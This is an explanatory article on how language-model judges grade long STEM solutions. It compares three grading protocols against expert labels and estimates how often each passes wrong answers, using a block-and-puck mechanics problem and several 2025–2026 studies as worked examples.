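# Grading Full STEM Solutions Against Full Reference Solutions with an LLM Judge, and the False Positives It Produces

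## What long-to-long grading is and how it can pass a wrong solution

A benchmark in science or mathematics is a fixed set of problems with known answers, and a language model's score is the share of problems it gets right. When solutions are long and free-form, a second language model, called the judge, now often decides which are right. In long-to-long (L2L) grading, the judge reads the tested model's full solution and a full reference solution written by an instructor or problem setter, then returns a verdict. The method is cheap and can handle answers in almost any form. It also passes some wrong solutions, which makes the tested model look more capable than it is.

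One mechanics problem serves as an example throughout. A block of mass M slides at speed v₀ towards a stationary puck of much smaller mass m. A wall stands a distance L beyond the puck, and all collisions are elastic, so the total kinetic energy never changes. The task is to find how close the block gets to the wall. The puck bounces between the block and the wall, faster each time, until its collisions with the block have stopped it. The answer is L√(m/M). Zhou sets the problem for students in *Physics Olympiad Handouts*, and Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) use it in *Classroom Final Exam* to illustrate their benchmark of 449 university course problems.

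### Why benchmark builders turned to judges

The obvious way to grade such an answer is with a program. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark of university competition mathematics, describes a typical one. The program strips formatting, so that 0.5 and 1/2 become the same string. It then parses the response's answer and the stored answer into symbolic expressions and subtracts one from the other. If the difference simplifies to zero, the answers match. It counts the answer as wrong if either string fails to parse or five seconds pass.

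A student could write the block's distance as L√(m/M) or as L√(mM)/M. A physicist would treat these as the same answer, but they are equal only when M is positive, so a program that treats M as an arbitrary symbol will not reduce their difference to zero. Other programs reject correct answers over simpler differences. PHYBench, a physics benchmark, scores answers by the edit distance between two expressions, and *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that it gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the stored answer was √6P/18, an equal expression. *TinyV* (2025) catalogues correct answers that hand-written rules reject, some only because of a plus sign in front of an infinity symbol.

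Units make it harder for a program to compare answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of equal answers in different units: 90° and 0.5π, and 3 hours and 180 minutes. Many problems also have several parts, each with its own kind of answer. *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses nine answer types for its physics problems, including intervals, ordered tuples and short phrases such as "tidal forces". The program also has to find the answer in the response before it can compare anything. In the *SCI-Verifier* test set (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which spans the sciences, the average response is about 2,980 tokens (word fragments) long and the average reference answer is 25.

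Programs of this kind almost never accept a wrong answer, but they often reject correct ones. Huang and colleagues tested three popular ones on mathematics, and over 99% of the answers they accepted were right. On average the programs recognised 86% of correct answers, and on a general-science set one of them recognised only 47%. They missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solve more of the problems whose answers are awkward to write down.

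The problem may be even worse in physics. Chen and colleagues ran a rule-based program on 6,720 attempts at olympiad sub-problems and sent everything it rejected to a judge. The program accepted 739 attempts, and the judge accepted another 1,753. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based program agreed with only 22% of the answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had deemed correct. Both figures need some caution because a language model decided which answers were correct, and if it accepted wrong ones, the program looks stricter than it is. The result from Huang and colleagues is better supported. They also used a model, GPT-4o, to label the answers, but they compared its labels with human ones on 1,000 examples and found close agreement.

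Language models had meanwhile become usable as graders. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied them mainly for rating chat assistants, whose open-ended answers no program could mark. For mathematics, they added reference-guided grading, which also gives the judge a reference solution, partly to reduce false positives. They had noticed that GPT-4 could misjudge answers to an elementary problem that it solved correctly when asked separately, because the answers it was judging misled it. In 20 trials on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct 14 times with the ordinary prompt and 3 times with a reference.

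### Three protocols and two kinds of error

Gao and colleagues distinguish three protocols by what the judge receives. Under L2L, it receives the whole response and the whole reference solution. Under long-to-short grading (L2S), it receives the whole response, but a short list of correct values replaces the reference solution. For the puck problem, the list has one entry, a variable x of type "formula", described as the minimum distance between the block and the wall, with the value L√(m/M).

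Short-to-short grading (S2S) splits the work into two calls to the judge model. In the first, the model reads the response together with a variable's name, type and description, and copies out the value the response gives, or "null" if it gives none. The model isn't shown the correct value in this call, so it cannot copy it by mistake. In the second, the model compares the copied value with the correct one, without seeing the long response. A response passes only if every variable on the list matches. An expert has to write and check this list for each problem, whereas L2L can use the instructor's solution as it is.

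Some benchmarks do not fit a single protocol. The grading prompt in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) supplies an expert solution and the model's solution, which is plain L2L. Chen and colleagues give their judge both full solutions, as in L2L, along with both short answers, but instruct it to compare only the final answers, as in S2S.

Under any protocol, a verdict falls into one of four cells:

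| | Response is correct | Response is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge marks it correct | True positive | False positive |
| Judge marks it wrong | False negative | True negative |

Rule-based programs mostly produce false negatives, which make models look weaker. With L2L, the main concern is false positives. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the judge marks correct, or one minus the true-negative rate. It is easy to confuse with the share of all verdicts that are false positives. If 40 of 100 responses are wrong and the judge accepts 8 of them, the false-positive rate is 20%, but only 8% of all verdicts are false positives.

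### A wrong response to the puck problem

The right answer has a neat derivation in Harvard Physics' *Block and bouncing ball* (2003), which uses a quantity that stays the same from one collision to the next. Just after a collision at distance x from the wall, let the block move towards the wall at speed v and the puck at the higher speed w. The puck bounces off the wall and meets the block again after a time t. Together the two cover a distance 2x in that time, so t = 2x/(v + w), and the next collision happens at distance

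x′ = x − vt = x(w − v)/(w + v).

In an elastic collision two bodies separate as fast as they approached, so the new speeds satisfy w′ − v′ = w + v. Multiplying the two equations gives

x′(w′ − v′) = x(w − v).

The gap times the relative speed, taken just after each collision, is therefore constant.

The first collision, at distance L, fixes the constant. The heavy block hardly slows from v₀, and the puck leaves at 2v₀. Their relative speed is 2v₀ − v₀ = v₀, so the constant is Lv₀. At the closest point the block has stopped and the puck has all the energy, so ½Mv₀² = ½mw² and w = v₀√(M/m). The final gap times w must equal Lv₀, so the gap is L√(m/M). If the block is 10,000 times as heavy as the puck and L is one metre, the block stops one centimetre from the wall.

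Now consider a constructed wrong response (no model wrote it):

1. The collisions are elastic, so the total kinetic energy stays the same.
2. The gap times the relative speed, just after each collision, is constant.
3. The first collision happens at distance L and sends the puck off at 2v₀, so the constant is 2Lv₀.
4. At the closest point the block is at rest and the puck has all the energy, so the puck's speed is v₀√(M/m).
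5. The least distance is therefore 2L√(m/M).

The mistake is in step 3. The puck leaves at 2v₀ relative to the floor, but its speed relative to the block is v₀. Steps 1, 2 and 4 are true, and step 5 follows from the earlier steps. The result is two centimetres instead of one.

A good student could make this mistake. Late in the motion the block has almost stopped, so the puck's own speed is nearly equal to the relative speed and either can be used. Zhou warns that the shortcut fails for the first few collisions. The gap times the puck's own speed is 2Lv₀ just after the first collision, 4/3 of Lv₀ after the second and 6/5 of Lv₀ after the third, and it approaches Lv₀ only after many. The wrong result also passes the usual sanity checks, because it has units of length, depends on the masses in the right way, and approaches zero as the puck gets lighter.

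### Three proposed causes

Under S2S, the judge compares 2L√(m/M) with L√(m/M) in the second call, and the extra factor of two is easy to see. Under L2L, the judge reads two derivations that match on almost every line. Gao and colleagues propose three reasons why it might pass the wrong one.

The partial-correctness illusion occurs when a judge accepts a response because most of its steps are right, even though its result is wrong. In the constructed response, energy conservation, the constant product and the puck's final speed are all correct, and a judge that considers the whole derivation may give them more weight than the wrong last line.

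Context-induced judge error is a wrong verdict caused by showing the judge a long response and the reference solution together. It could happen here in two ways. Both texts give 2v₀ as the puck's speed after the first collision, so a judge that looks for overlap would find a match at the point where the response goes wrong. The judge could also take L√(m/M), which appears at the end of the reference, to be the response's result without checking what the response wrote.

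The third proposal is fluency bias, in which the judge accepts a response more readily because it is coherent and well written. Suppose the constructed response ended by remarking, correctly, that the distance shrinks as the puck gets lighter, as one would expect. The remark would not fix step 3, but it would make the solution read as if its author had checked it.

Gao and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. Their comparison with expert labels found the most false positives under L2L, but that result alone does not show which cause was responsible. An L2S judge still reads the long response, so the partial-correctness illusion and fluency bias could both mislead it; only context-induced error, as they define it, needs the reference solution. Later evidence has to show how much each cause contributes, and the three explanations predict different results. Removing the reference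 solution should eliminate context-induced error, though it also removes the judge's help in spotting mistakes. Rewriting the same faulty derivation in clumsy prose should weaken fluency bias without affecting the other two. The judge may also simply get the algebra wrong and treat 2L√(m/M) as equivalent to L√(m/M), which could happen under S2S too.

### A right result or a sound derivation

So far, "wrong" has meant that the result is wrong. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) use "false positive" for nearly the opposite case, a response whose final answer is right but whose reasoning is flawed. They also calculate their false-positive rate as a share of the responses that the automatic check accepted, so their percentages aren't comparable with a rate calculated as a share of wrong responses.

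Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, use the term the same way and sort the flaws into six types. One is numerical coincidence, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. Another is the "miracle step", where the correct expression appears without justification after invalid work. They tested models on 32 questions that a small model had answered correctly only by bad reasoning, and found unsound reasoning behind right answers in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini, both 2025 models. Because the questions were selected this way, the results show that strong models also have the problem but give little evidence of how common it is on ordinary questions.

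The puck problem allows this kind of failure too. A second constructed response could claim that the gap times the puck's own speed is constant from the start, set the constant to Lv₀ because L and v₀ are the only length and speed in the problem, and arrive at L√(m/M). The result is right, but the claim is false for the early collisions and the value of the constant is a guess. Zhou's version of the problem also asks for the distance "by explicitly analyzing each collision", which this response never does.

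Accepting this response is a true positive if "correct" means a right result, and a false positive if it means a sound derivation. Under the second standard, S2S will make this error every time because it discards the derivation before comparing anything, whereas an L2L judge at least receives the faulty steps. A protocol's measured accuracy can therefore depend on whether the human experts marked the result or the derivation. Chen and colleagues use the first standard, instructing the judge in their prompt not to grade the derivation or count imperfect reasoning against a matching answer. A proof has no short value to compare, so the judge can only grade the derivation.

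## A direct comparison of three grading protocols against expert labels

In February 2026, Gao and colleagues assembled a set of expert-marked responses and ran all three protocols on it with the same judge. L2L's grades differed from the experts' on about one response in ten, and in roughly two thirds of those cases L2L had passed a wrong solution. S2S, which Gao's team designed as a stricter alternative, produced grades that differed from the experts' on about one response in fifty.

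### The design

The comparison covers the benchmark's 305 text-only problems and leaves out the 144 that come with images. Of the 305 problems, 113 are in physics and 98 in mathematics. The rest are in economics, electrical engineering, computer science and other subjects. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then the second-best model on the benchmark, wrote the responses, and domain experts marked each one correct or incorrect. A single judge model then graded the responses under L2L, L2S and S2S. Gao and colleagues call this judge "GPT-mini" and give no version number.

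The responses and the judge stay the same, so any difference in accuracy must come from the material the judge receives and the instructions in its prompt.

Every result below is measured against the expert labels, which Gao and colleagues describe only briefly. They recruited 17 annotators with at least a master's degree, who spent 945 hours screening, revising and checking the benchmark's problems. They do not report whether the same people marked the responses, how many experts saw each response, or how often the experts agreed.

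### How S2S reaches a verdict

Before any grading, experts write down the values that a correct response must contain. For a problem with n such values, the annotation is a set

V = {(v₁, d₁, x₁, t₁), …, (vₙ, dₙ, xₙ, tₙ)},

where v is a variable's name, d its description, x its correct value and t its type, which is "numeric", "formula" or "other". The puck problem has one entry. A problem that asks for a force, a speed and a time would have three.

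In the extraction call, the judge model receives the question, the response, and each variable's name, description and type. The prompt restricts the model to values that appear in the response and requires exactly one item per variable, in the original order. If a problem asks for x, y and z and the response gives only x, the output is the value of x followed by two "null" entries. If the model dropped the missing items, later values could line up with the wrong variables. The type sets the format: a bare number without its unit for "numeric", a LaTeX expression for "formula", and the exact text for "other".

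The comparison call handles one variable at a time. The judge model receives the variable's name, the correct value, the extracted value and, optionally, some context from the question. It decides whether the two values are equivalent, using examples such as 1/2 and 0.5, or √16 and 4. It compares sets without regard to order and vectors component by component. The model returns a verdict, an explanation and a confidence level of high, medium or low. Gao and colleagues don't describe any use for the confidence level, such as sending doubtful cases to a person.

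A response passes only if, for every variable i from 1 to n, the extracted value x̂ᵢ is equivalent to xᵢ. A response with two of its three values right therefore fails. Gao and colleagues also report a partial-credit score, which gives that response two thirds of a point. Gemini 3 Flash got 66.0% on the partial-credit score and 58.7% on the strict one.

### Weak spots in the S2S prompts

The two prompts treat units inconsistently. The comparison prompt tells the judge to accept 100 cm as a match for 1 m, but the extraction prompt has already removed the unit from every numeric value.

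Suppose the puck problem had used numbers, with a block 10,000 times as heavy as the puck, a wall one metre away, and a stored answer of 0.01, in metres. The model would extract 1 from the correct response "1 cm", which does not match the stored answer. It would extract 0.01 from the response "0.01 cm", which matches even though the response is wrong by a factor of 100. Naming the unit in the description would help only if the model converted the value while extracting it, which the prompt does not ask it to do.

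Formulas can lose information in a similar way. A response might define r = m/M early on and finish with the correct answer, L√r. The comparison call then receives L√r without the definition of r, which isn't in the question either. An L2S judge could find the definition in the response.

Some responses also contain more than one candidate value. A model might first give L√(m/M), then change its answer to 2L√(m/M). The printed extraction prompt does not specify that the last value counts, so the judge model could copy the earlier one and pass a wrong response. The judge's input also includes the question, so a capable judge might correct an error while copying the answer, even though the prompt forbids using anything outside the response.

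S2S is strict because every variable must match. If the comparison call wrongly rejected 1% of correct values, a correct response with five values would fail about 5% of the time. A response with two wrong values passes only if the judge makes two mistakes. S2S should therefore lean towards false negatives, as it does in the results.

### The results

| Protocol | Agreement with experts | AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 | False negatives | False positives |
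|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2L | 89.67 ± 0.75% | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 11.00 ± 2.55 | 20.50 ± 1.12 |
| L2S | 96.72 ± 0.40% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.50 ± 0.50 | 8.50 ± 1.50 |
| S2S | 98.03 ± 0.77% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 4.75 ± 1.79 | 1.25 ± 0.83 |

The last two columns count responses out of 305. They contain fractions because they are averages over repeated runs. There were probably four runs, since every count is a multiple of a quarter and the spreads match the standard deviations of four whole numbers. If so, the L2L runs must have produced 19, 20, 21 and 22 false positives, and the S2S runs 0, 1, 2 and 2. No L2S run can have produced more than 11, so the order of the protocols is not the result of one unusual run.

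The spreads measure only how much the verdicts vary from run to run. The choice of problems is a larger source of uncertainty, which the spreads don't include.

The printed precision and recall are less informative than they look. Precision normally means the share of accepted responses that are right, and recall the share of right responses that the judge accepts. L2L accepted about 94% of the right responses, but its printed recall is 0.90. The printed figures are consistent with averages over the "correct" and "incorrect" classes, weighted by class size. Recall averaged this way always equals overall agreement. These averages don't show that L2L is almost three times as likely to accept a wrong response as to reject a right one.

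### From counts to error rates

Gao and colleagues do not report error rates or the number of responses the experts marked wrong, which is needed to calculate them. Their other results allow an estimate of that number. In the main results, which use S2S, Gemini 3 Flash solved 179 of the 305 problems. S2S wrongly rejected 4.75 responses on average and wrongly accepted 1.25, so the experts must have passed about 179 + 4.75 − 1.25 = 182.5 and failed about 122.5.

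This assumes that the main run was typical of the repeated ones. We can check the result against the AUC column. AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of right responses accepted against the share of wrong responses accepted. For yes-or-no verdicts, it equals the average of the share of right responses accepted and the share of wrong responses rejected. With 182.5 right and 122.5 wrong responses, the three protocols should have AUCs of 0.89, 0.96 and 0.98, which match the printed values. Because of rounding, any number of wrong responses from 121 to 139 would also match, but L2L's false-positive rate stays between 15% and 17% across that range.

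The table below gives the rates and scores estimated in this way, with 95% intervals that treat the problems as a random sample.

| | L2L | L2S | S2S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses accepted | 17% (11–24%) | 7% (4–13%) | 1% (0–5%) |
| Right responses rejected | 6% (3–10%) | 1% (0–3%) | 3% (1–6%) |
| Responses passed | 192 | 189.5 | 179 |
| Resulting score | 63.0% | 62.1% | 58.7% |
| Difference from the experts' 59.8% | +3.1 points | +2.3 points | −1.1 points |

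The intervals for L2L and L2S overlap slightly, but both protocols graded the same responses, so the difference between them is less uncertain than the overlap suggests. Even if they had passed entirely different wrong responses, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 20.5 to 8.5 only about one time in twenty. If both passed some of the same wrong responses, which seems likely, chance is an even weaker explanation.

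### How two kinds of error cancel

L2L accepted one wrong response in six but would have raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by only about three points. The 11 correct responses it rejected offset more than half of the 20.5 wrong ones it accepted. Without those false negatives, the score would have been 66.6%, almost seven points too high.

A benchmark builder who compared only the totals, which differ by three points, could miss how unreliable the individual verdicts are. About one in nine of the responses L2L passed was wrong, and about one in ten of those it rejected was right. These errors matter to anyone who uses the verdicts individually. Gao and colleagues, for example, went on to study, step by step, the problems that Gemini 3 Flash had failed. L2L would have given them about 113 problems, including 11 that the model had solved, and would have left out about 20 that it had failed.

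L2S made about a third as many errors as L2L but inflated the score by nearly three quarters as much, because 8.5 of its 10 errors were false positives, with few false negatives to offset them. The larger offset in L2L also makes it awkward to improve. If a better prompt stopped the judge from rejecting unfamiliar but valid derivations, the verdicts would become more accurate, but the score would move further from the true value.

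### Clues about the causes

Gao and colleagues offer the partial-correctness illusion, context-induced judge error and fluency bias as reasons for L2L's false positives. Their results narrow the possibilities a little. Replacing the reference solution with a list of values removed 12 of the 20.5 false positives. Context-induced error could explain a drop of that size, because it occurs only when the judge sees the reference solution. But the list also describes each value the judge should look for, while an L2L judge has to work out which lines of the instructor's solution contain the answer, so the improvement might come from the clearer target.

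The 8.5 false positives under L2S need another explanation, since that judge was not given the reference solution. All but about one of them disappeared under S2S, where the judge was not shown the response during the comparison. Both the partial-correctness illusion and fluency bias could explain this, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. The result does count against a simpler explanation, that the judge cannot tell 2L√(m/M) from L√(m/M), because it would then make the same mistakes under S2S. However, the judge may check algebra less carefully when it has pages of text to read.

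None of the three proposed causes explains L2L's 11 false negatives. L2S produced only 1.5, so the reference solution seems to make the judge too harsh on some responses as well as too lenient on others. The judge may be penalising responses for taking a different route from the reference. For the puck problem, the instructor's solution treats the later collisions as a continuous change and integrates, while the derivation from Harvard Physics finds a quantity that stays exactly constant from one collision to the next. Both are valid and reach the same result, but they share few lines.

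*SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges, offers some support for this. The judges sometimes rejected correct solutions to competition mathematics problems because the solutions used uncommon notation or non-standard derivations. For the three best judges, 60–65% of errors were false positives, close to L2L's 65%. The match may be a coincidence, because this share depends on the responses as well as the judge. If 90% of the responses had been correct, L2L's error rates would have produced mostly false negatives.

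### What could have tilted the comparison

The experts' standard affects which protocol looks best. Gao and colleagues do not say whether the experts marked the derivation as well as the result, but the figures suggest they marked only the result. S2S accepts right results reached by bad reasoning. If the experts had failed such responses, each would count as a false positive for S2S, which had only 1.25. Either Gemini 3 Flash almost never reached a right result by unsound steps, or the experts did not mark it down for doing so. The second is more likely on problems this hard, because Mang and colleagues often found unsound reasoning behind right answers, although they had picked questions likely to reveal it.

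If the experts graded only the final results, the comparison favours the protocols that do the same. Some of L2L's 11 false negatives could then be responses with correct results that the judge rejected because of a real gap in the derivation. Its 20.5 false positives are harder to explain this way, since a response with a wrong result fails whether the grader checks the result or the full solution.

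The wording of the prompts could matter as much as the protocol. Gao and colleagues print the two S2S prompts, with some of the comparison rules left out, but do not print the L2L or L2S prompts. The S2S comparison prompt contains detailed advice on equivalent forms. If the L2L judge was simply asked whether the response was correct, part of the gap may come from S2S having a better prompt. Instructing the L2L judge to find the response's final result, write it out and compare it with the reference's result might have narrowed the gap. Chen and colleagues give their judge similar instructions for physics problems.

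The problems also suited S2S. While building the benchmark, experts checked that each solution was "verifiable under our evaluation protocol", meaning the variable-based one, and removed problems without a well-defined answer. On unfiltered coursework, S2S would have to grade more answers that don't reduce to a list of values.

Gao and colleagues both designed and tested S2S, and they do not say whether they refined its prompts on the same 305 responses they used for the test. If they did, its 98% agreement is probably optimistic, even without any bad faith, because people naturally fix the failures they notice.

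Finally, the 17% is an estimate for one pairing of model and judge, since all the responses came from Gemini 3 Flash and a single judge graded them. Gemini 3 Flash was a strong model at the time, so its mistakes may be subtler than a weaker model's and could be harder for a judge to catch. A larger judge might catch more of them. Gao and colleagues also don't break the results down by subject, so we can't tell whether the rate is the same for physics and economics.

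### Later versions and stronger judges

Gao and colleagues later posted a second version of the paper, whose abstract gives the same scores for the top two models as the first. Their code is public. OpenTrain AI, a site that tracks implementations of AI papers, gives February 2026 as the date of the repository's last change and lists no confirmed independent implementation. No published study appears to have repeated the three-way comparison with a stronger judge.

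Two physics studies from 2026 did test stronger judges, with different designs. *PhysElite* (2026), an olympiad physics benchmark, averages the marks of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each judge is prompted to evaluate the main steps against the problem and the reference answer, and not to penalise valid alternative derivations. On 800 responses also marked by humans, the average gap between the judges' and human marks was 0.07 for numerical answers, 0.09 for symbolic expressions and 0.12 for qualitative conclusions, where 1 is fully correct.

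Those gaps are small, but they cannot be turned into a false-positive rate. An average gap of 0.09 could mean that the judges gave full marks to 9 worthless responses in every 100, or that they were slightly off on all of them. The one disagreement that *PhysElite* describes in detail shows that strong judges can also mark down a right result when they assess the steps. A response to a thermodynamics problem used a standard formula for the entropy change of each of two balls and reached the correct answer. The human expert gave full marks because the formula already follows from integrating along a reversible path. The judge accepted the final answer but marked the response down, evidently because it required more than the formula.

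The second study concerns context-induced error. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, mark 1,151 answers to school and university physics questions. In one condition the judges received a deliberately false solution as the reference. Their marks became much less accurate, and they gave many correct answers close to zero because the answers differed from the false solution.

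So these judges relied heavily on the reference, but not in the way that would produce L2L's false positives. They detected the conflict between the answer and the reference and graded by the reference, whereas a judge that mistook the reference's result for the student's would have found no conflict and given the marks. The conflict was easy to detect in this test because the answers that received near-zero marks differed substantially from the false solution, and a stray factor of two at the end of an otherwise matching derivation is harder to spot.

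## How much of a wrong solution is right

The partial-correctness illusion arises only when a wrong solution contains a lot of correct work. A language model could easily produce such a solution by making one mistake in a long derivation. Two benchmarks that tested single steps as well as final results give an idea of how often this happens.

### Single steps on failed problems

To see where Gemini 3 Flash went wrong, Gao and colleagues had a language model split each reference solution into a chain of short questions with checkable answers. Human annotators then reviewed the chains, which average 10.7 steps for the text-only problems.

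One 11-step chain solves for the current in a wire that joins two metal plates. A slab of slightly conducting material sits between the plates and starts with electric charge spread evenly through it. Steps 1 to 5 express the current as two terms that depend on the charge density, steps 6 to 8 derive how the density decays, and steps 9 to 11 combine the results. The two terms cancel, so the current is zero.

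Gao and colleagues then tested Gemini 3 Flash on each step of the problems it had failed. The model received the original problem, the earlier steps with their correct answers, and the question for the current step. It was right about 80–90% of the time at most positions in the chain of steps, over eight attempts per step.

This doesn't mean that 80–90% of the steps in its failed solutions were right, because the test removed two difficulties the model faces when it solves a problem alone. It has to decide what to work out next, and it has to build on whatever it has already written. Even at this success rate, a model would usually fail the whole problem. If it gets each step right 85% of the time, its chance of getting 11 steps in a row right is 17%.

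For most models, the partial-credit score (variable accuracy) was about 5 to 7 points higher than the strict score (question accuracy). The whole gap comes from failed responses. Gemini 3 Flash failed 41.3% of the text-only problems and had a gap of 7.3 points, so its failed responses got an average of about 18% (7.3/41.3) of the required values right. Since most of the results were wrong, if those responses were mostly right, the correct work was in the derivations.

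### One mistake in eleven steps

Suppose a solution has 11 steps, and each is independently right with probability 0.95. The chance that all are right is 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57, so 43% of solutions fail. The average number of wrong steps per solution is 11 × 0.05 = 0.55. Since all the wrong steps are in failed solutions, a failed solution has 0.55/0.43 ≈ 1.3 of them on average, and about 88% of its steps are right.

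The steps in a real solution depend on each other. In the slab problem, suppose a response dropped the minus sign in step 8, where it differentiates the decaying charge density. The two terms would then add instead of cancelling, and the response would report a current that gradually dies away. That result has the right units and sounds plausible. The only mistake is in step 8, but it makes steps 9, 10 and 11 wrong too.

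A marker could count either 10 or 7 of the 11 steps as right. Under the more generous rule, used in the judge prompt in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), valid reasoning from an earlier wrong result is not counted as an error. Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026) take the strict view in *Reason, Reward, Refine*, where they say that an error at any step of a small model's physics solution corrupts every later inference.

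The choice makes a large difference to the calculation. If the first mistake spoils every later step, the average number of right steps in a failed solution is

Σ (k − 1) × 0.95ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.05 / 0.43 ≈ 4.5, for k from 1 to 11,

where k is the position of the first mistake. Only 41% of the steps are then right, instead of 88%. Most real solutions should fall somewhere in between, because some later steps don't use the wrong result. In the puck response, the mistake is in step 3, but the puck's final speed in step 4 is still correct.

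### Step scores in olympiad physics

*PhysElite* graded the steps that models wrote. Judges split each response into its main steps and gave each one a mark of 1, 0.5 or 0. A step got 0.5 if it had the right idea but contained a local slip, missed a condition or was incomplete. The step score is the average mark as a percentage.

All 18 models had higher step scores than answer accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 had a step score of 49.6 and an answer accuracy of 28.1%, while Grok 4.2 had 47.6 and 33.7%. (These figures are from the paper's results table. Its text puts the ratio for Opus at roughly 2.1, but the table gives 1.8.)

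A response with a small flaw in every step would get a step score of 50, the same as one with half its steps fully right and the rest wrong. The judge also varies in how it treats errors carried over from earlier steps. In one optics problem, Opus derived the correct formula for the thickness of a film but misread a spacing from a graph, and got 11.5 micrometres instead of about 50. The judge gave its five steps 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0.5, with the half mark for correctly substituting the wrong spacing. In a thermodynamics problem, another model made an algebraic slip and then correctly integrated the wrong expression, but the same judge gave that integration zero.

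The step scores also include responses with right answers, which earn much of the credit. If those responses all got full marks, Opus's failed responses averaged (49.6 − 28.1)/(100 − 28.1), or 30%, and Grok's averaged 21%. If the right-answer responses averaged only 80%, these figures rise to 38% and 31%. Under either assumption, much less than half of the typical failed response was right.

Other results from *PhysElite* support this. Opus's first imperfect step was, on average, step 2.48. In a sample of 100 of its wrong responses, about two thirds failed because Opus misread the problem or diagram or misapplied a physical law. Algebraic and numerical mistakes, which can leave most of a derivation intact, accounted for 24%. Failures confined to the last step were rarer still, and Opus had the highest rate of any model, at 7.8%. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in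 LLMs* (2026) also found that errors were concentrated in the first half of reasoning chains.

Wrong solutions that are mostly right could still explain many of L2L's false positives, even if they are a minority of wrong solutions, because the L2L judge accepted only about one wrong response in six. They may also be more common in coursework than in olympiad problems, since a model that is closer to solving a problem probably gets further before going wrong. Opus solved 53% of Gao and colleagues' text-only problems, almost twice its rate on *PhysElite*.

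### Which judges would pass a mostly right solution

A judge that forms an overall impression might pass any solution in which at least 80% of the steps look right. In an 11-step solution, it would tolerate two wrong steps. In the independent-steps calculation, 96% of failed solutions have only one or two wrong steps, so this judge would pass nearly all of them. If the first mistake instead spoils every later step, it would pass only the 14% of failed solutions whose first mistake is in the last two steps.

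The second figure is close to L2L's estimated 17%, but the agreement means little because the 80% threshold and the 95% reliability are both arbitrary. The first figure is more informative. If failed solutions were 88% right, a judge that only weighed correct steps against incorrect ones should have passed far more of them than the L2L judge did.

A judge that checks the result would fail all these solutions, however many steps were right. In the slab problem, it would only have to notice that a decaying current isn't zero. A judge could also check every step and reject the solution if any step fails. *Mastering Olympiad-Level Physics with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a reviewer that works this way and assumes the earlier steps are correct when checking each new one. The paper's reason for this design is that a single overall judgment often overlooks subtle errors in long derivations.

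### Planting one error in a correct solution

Step scores show that some wrong solutions are mostly right, but not whether judges accept them for that reason. Researchers can test this by planting an error in a correct solution and checking whether judges detect it.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) did this with 720 correct mathematics solutions, making four altered copies of each with wrong numbers close to the right ones. The judges saw the problem and the solution but no reference, and had to decide whether the reasoning was sound. The table gives the share of solutions they accepted.

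| Change to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed wherever it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The fourth row comes closest to the partial-correctness illusion, since the reasoning is intact and only the answer is wrong. The two larger judges accepted 18% and 34% of these solutions, while R1-distill, a much smaller model, accepted 71%. The prompt may explain some of these acceptances, because it stressed the reasoning over the final answer. A judge could have approved a sound derivation and treated the wrong number at the end as a typo.

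That explanation doesn't work for the last row, where the wrong answer also appears in the reasoning. The two larger judges accepted more of these solutions, even though they contained more errors. They seem to have given credit when the derivation agreed with the answer, as it still does after most natural mistakes. The puck response, for instance, ends with 2L√(m/M) because its earlier steps lead there. The size of the error also mattered. Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of these solutions when the wrong answer was within 1% of the right one, but only 26% when it was more than double the right one.

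Changing a number anywhere from 40% to 70% of the way through a solution had no measurable effect on the judge's grading. The final answers were still right, so accepting these solutions is a false positive only if the derivation must also be correct. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check whether later steps used the altered number, so some of the changes may have been harmless.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, on school and competition mathematics. Stronger models did better on wrong answers, and every model marked down at least 97.4% of solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. When the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed, the best model, Claude Fable 5, caught 83% and GPT-5 caught 52%. The models found circular arguments fairly easily but often didn't notice when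 an essential step had been removed.

The 97.4% is weaker evidence against the illusion than it looks. Any mark below 3 out of 3 counted as catching the error, so a judge that gave a nearly right solution 2 out of 3 would have succeeded. The wrong solutions also weren't designed to be mostly right. And the models could solve almost all the problems themselves, so a judge could compare a solution's answer with its own, which it can't do reliably on problems too hard for it.

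### Where the error is and what kind it is

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 correct solutions with a median of 13 steps and had a language model rewrite one step in each so that it no longer followed from the previous ones. Three judges, shown only the solution up to that step and asked whether the step followed, caught 83–95% of the errors. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were better at catching errors that came later in the solution, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did about equally well throughout.

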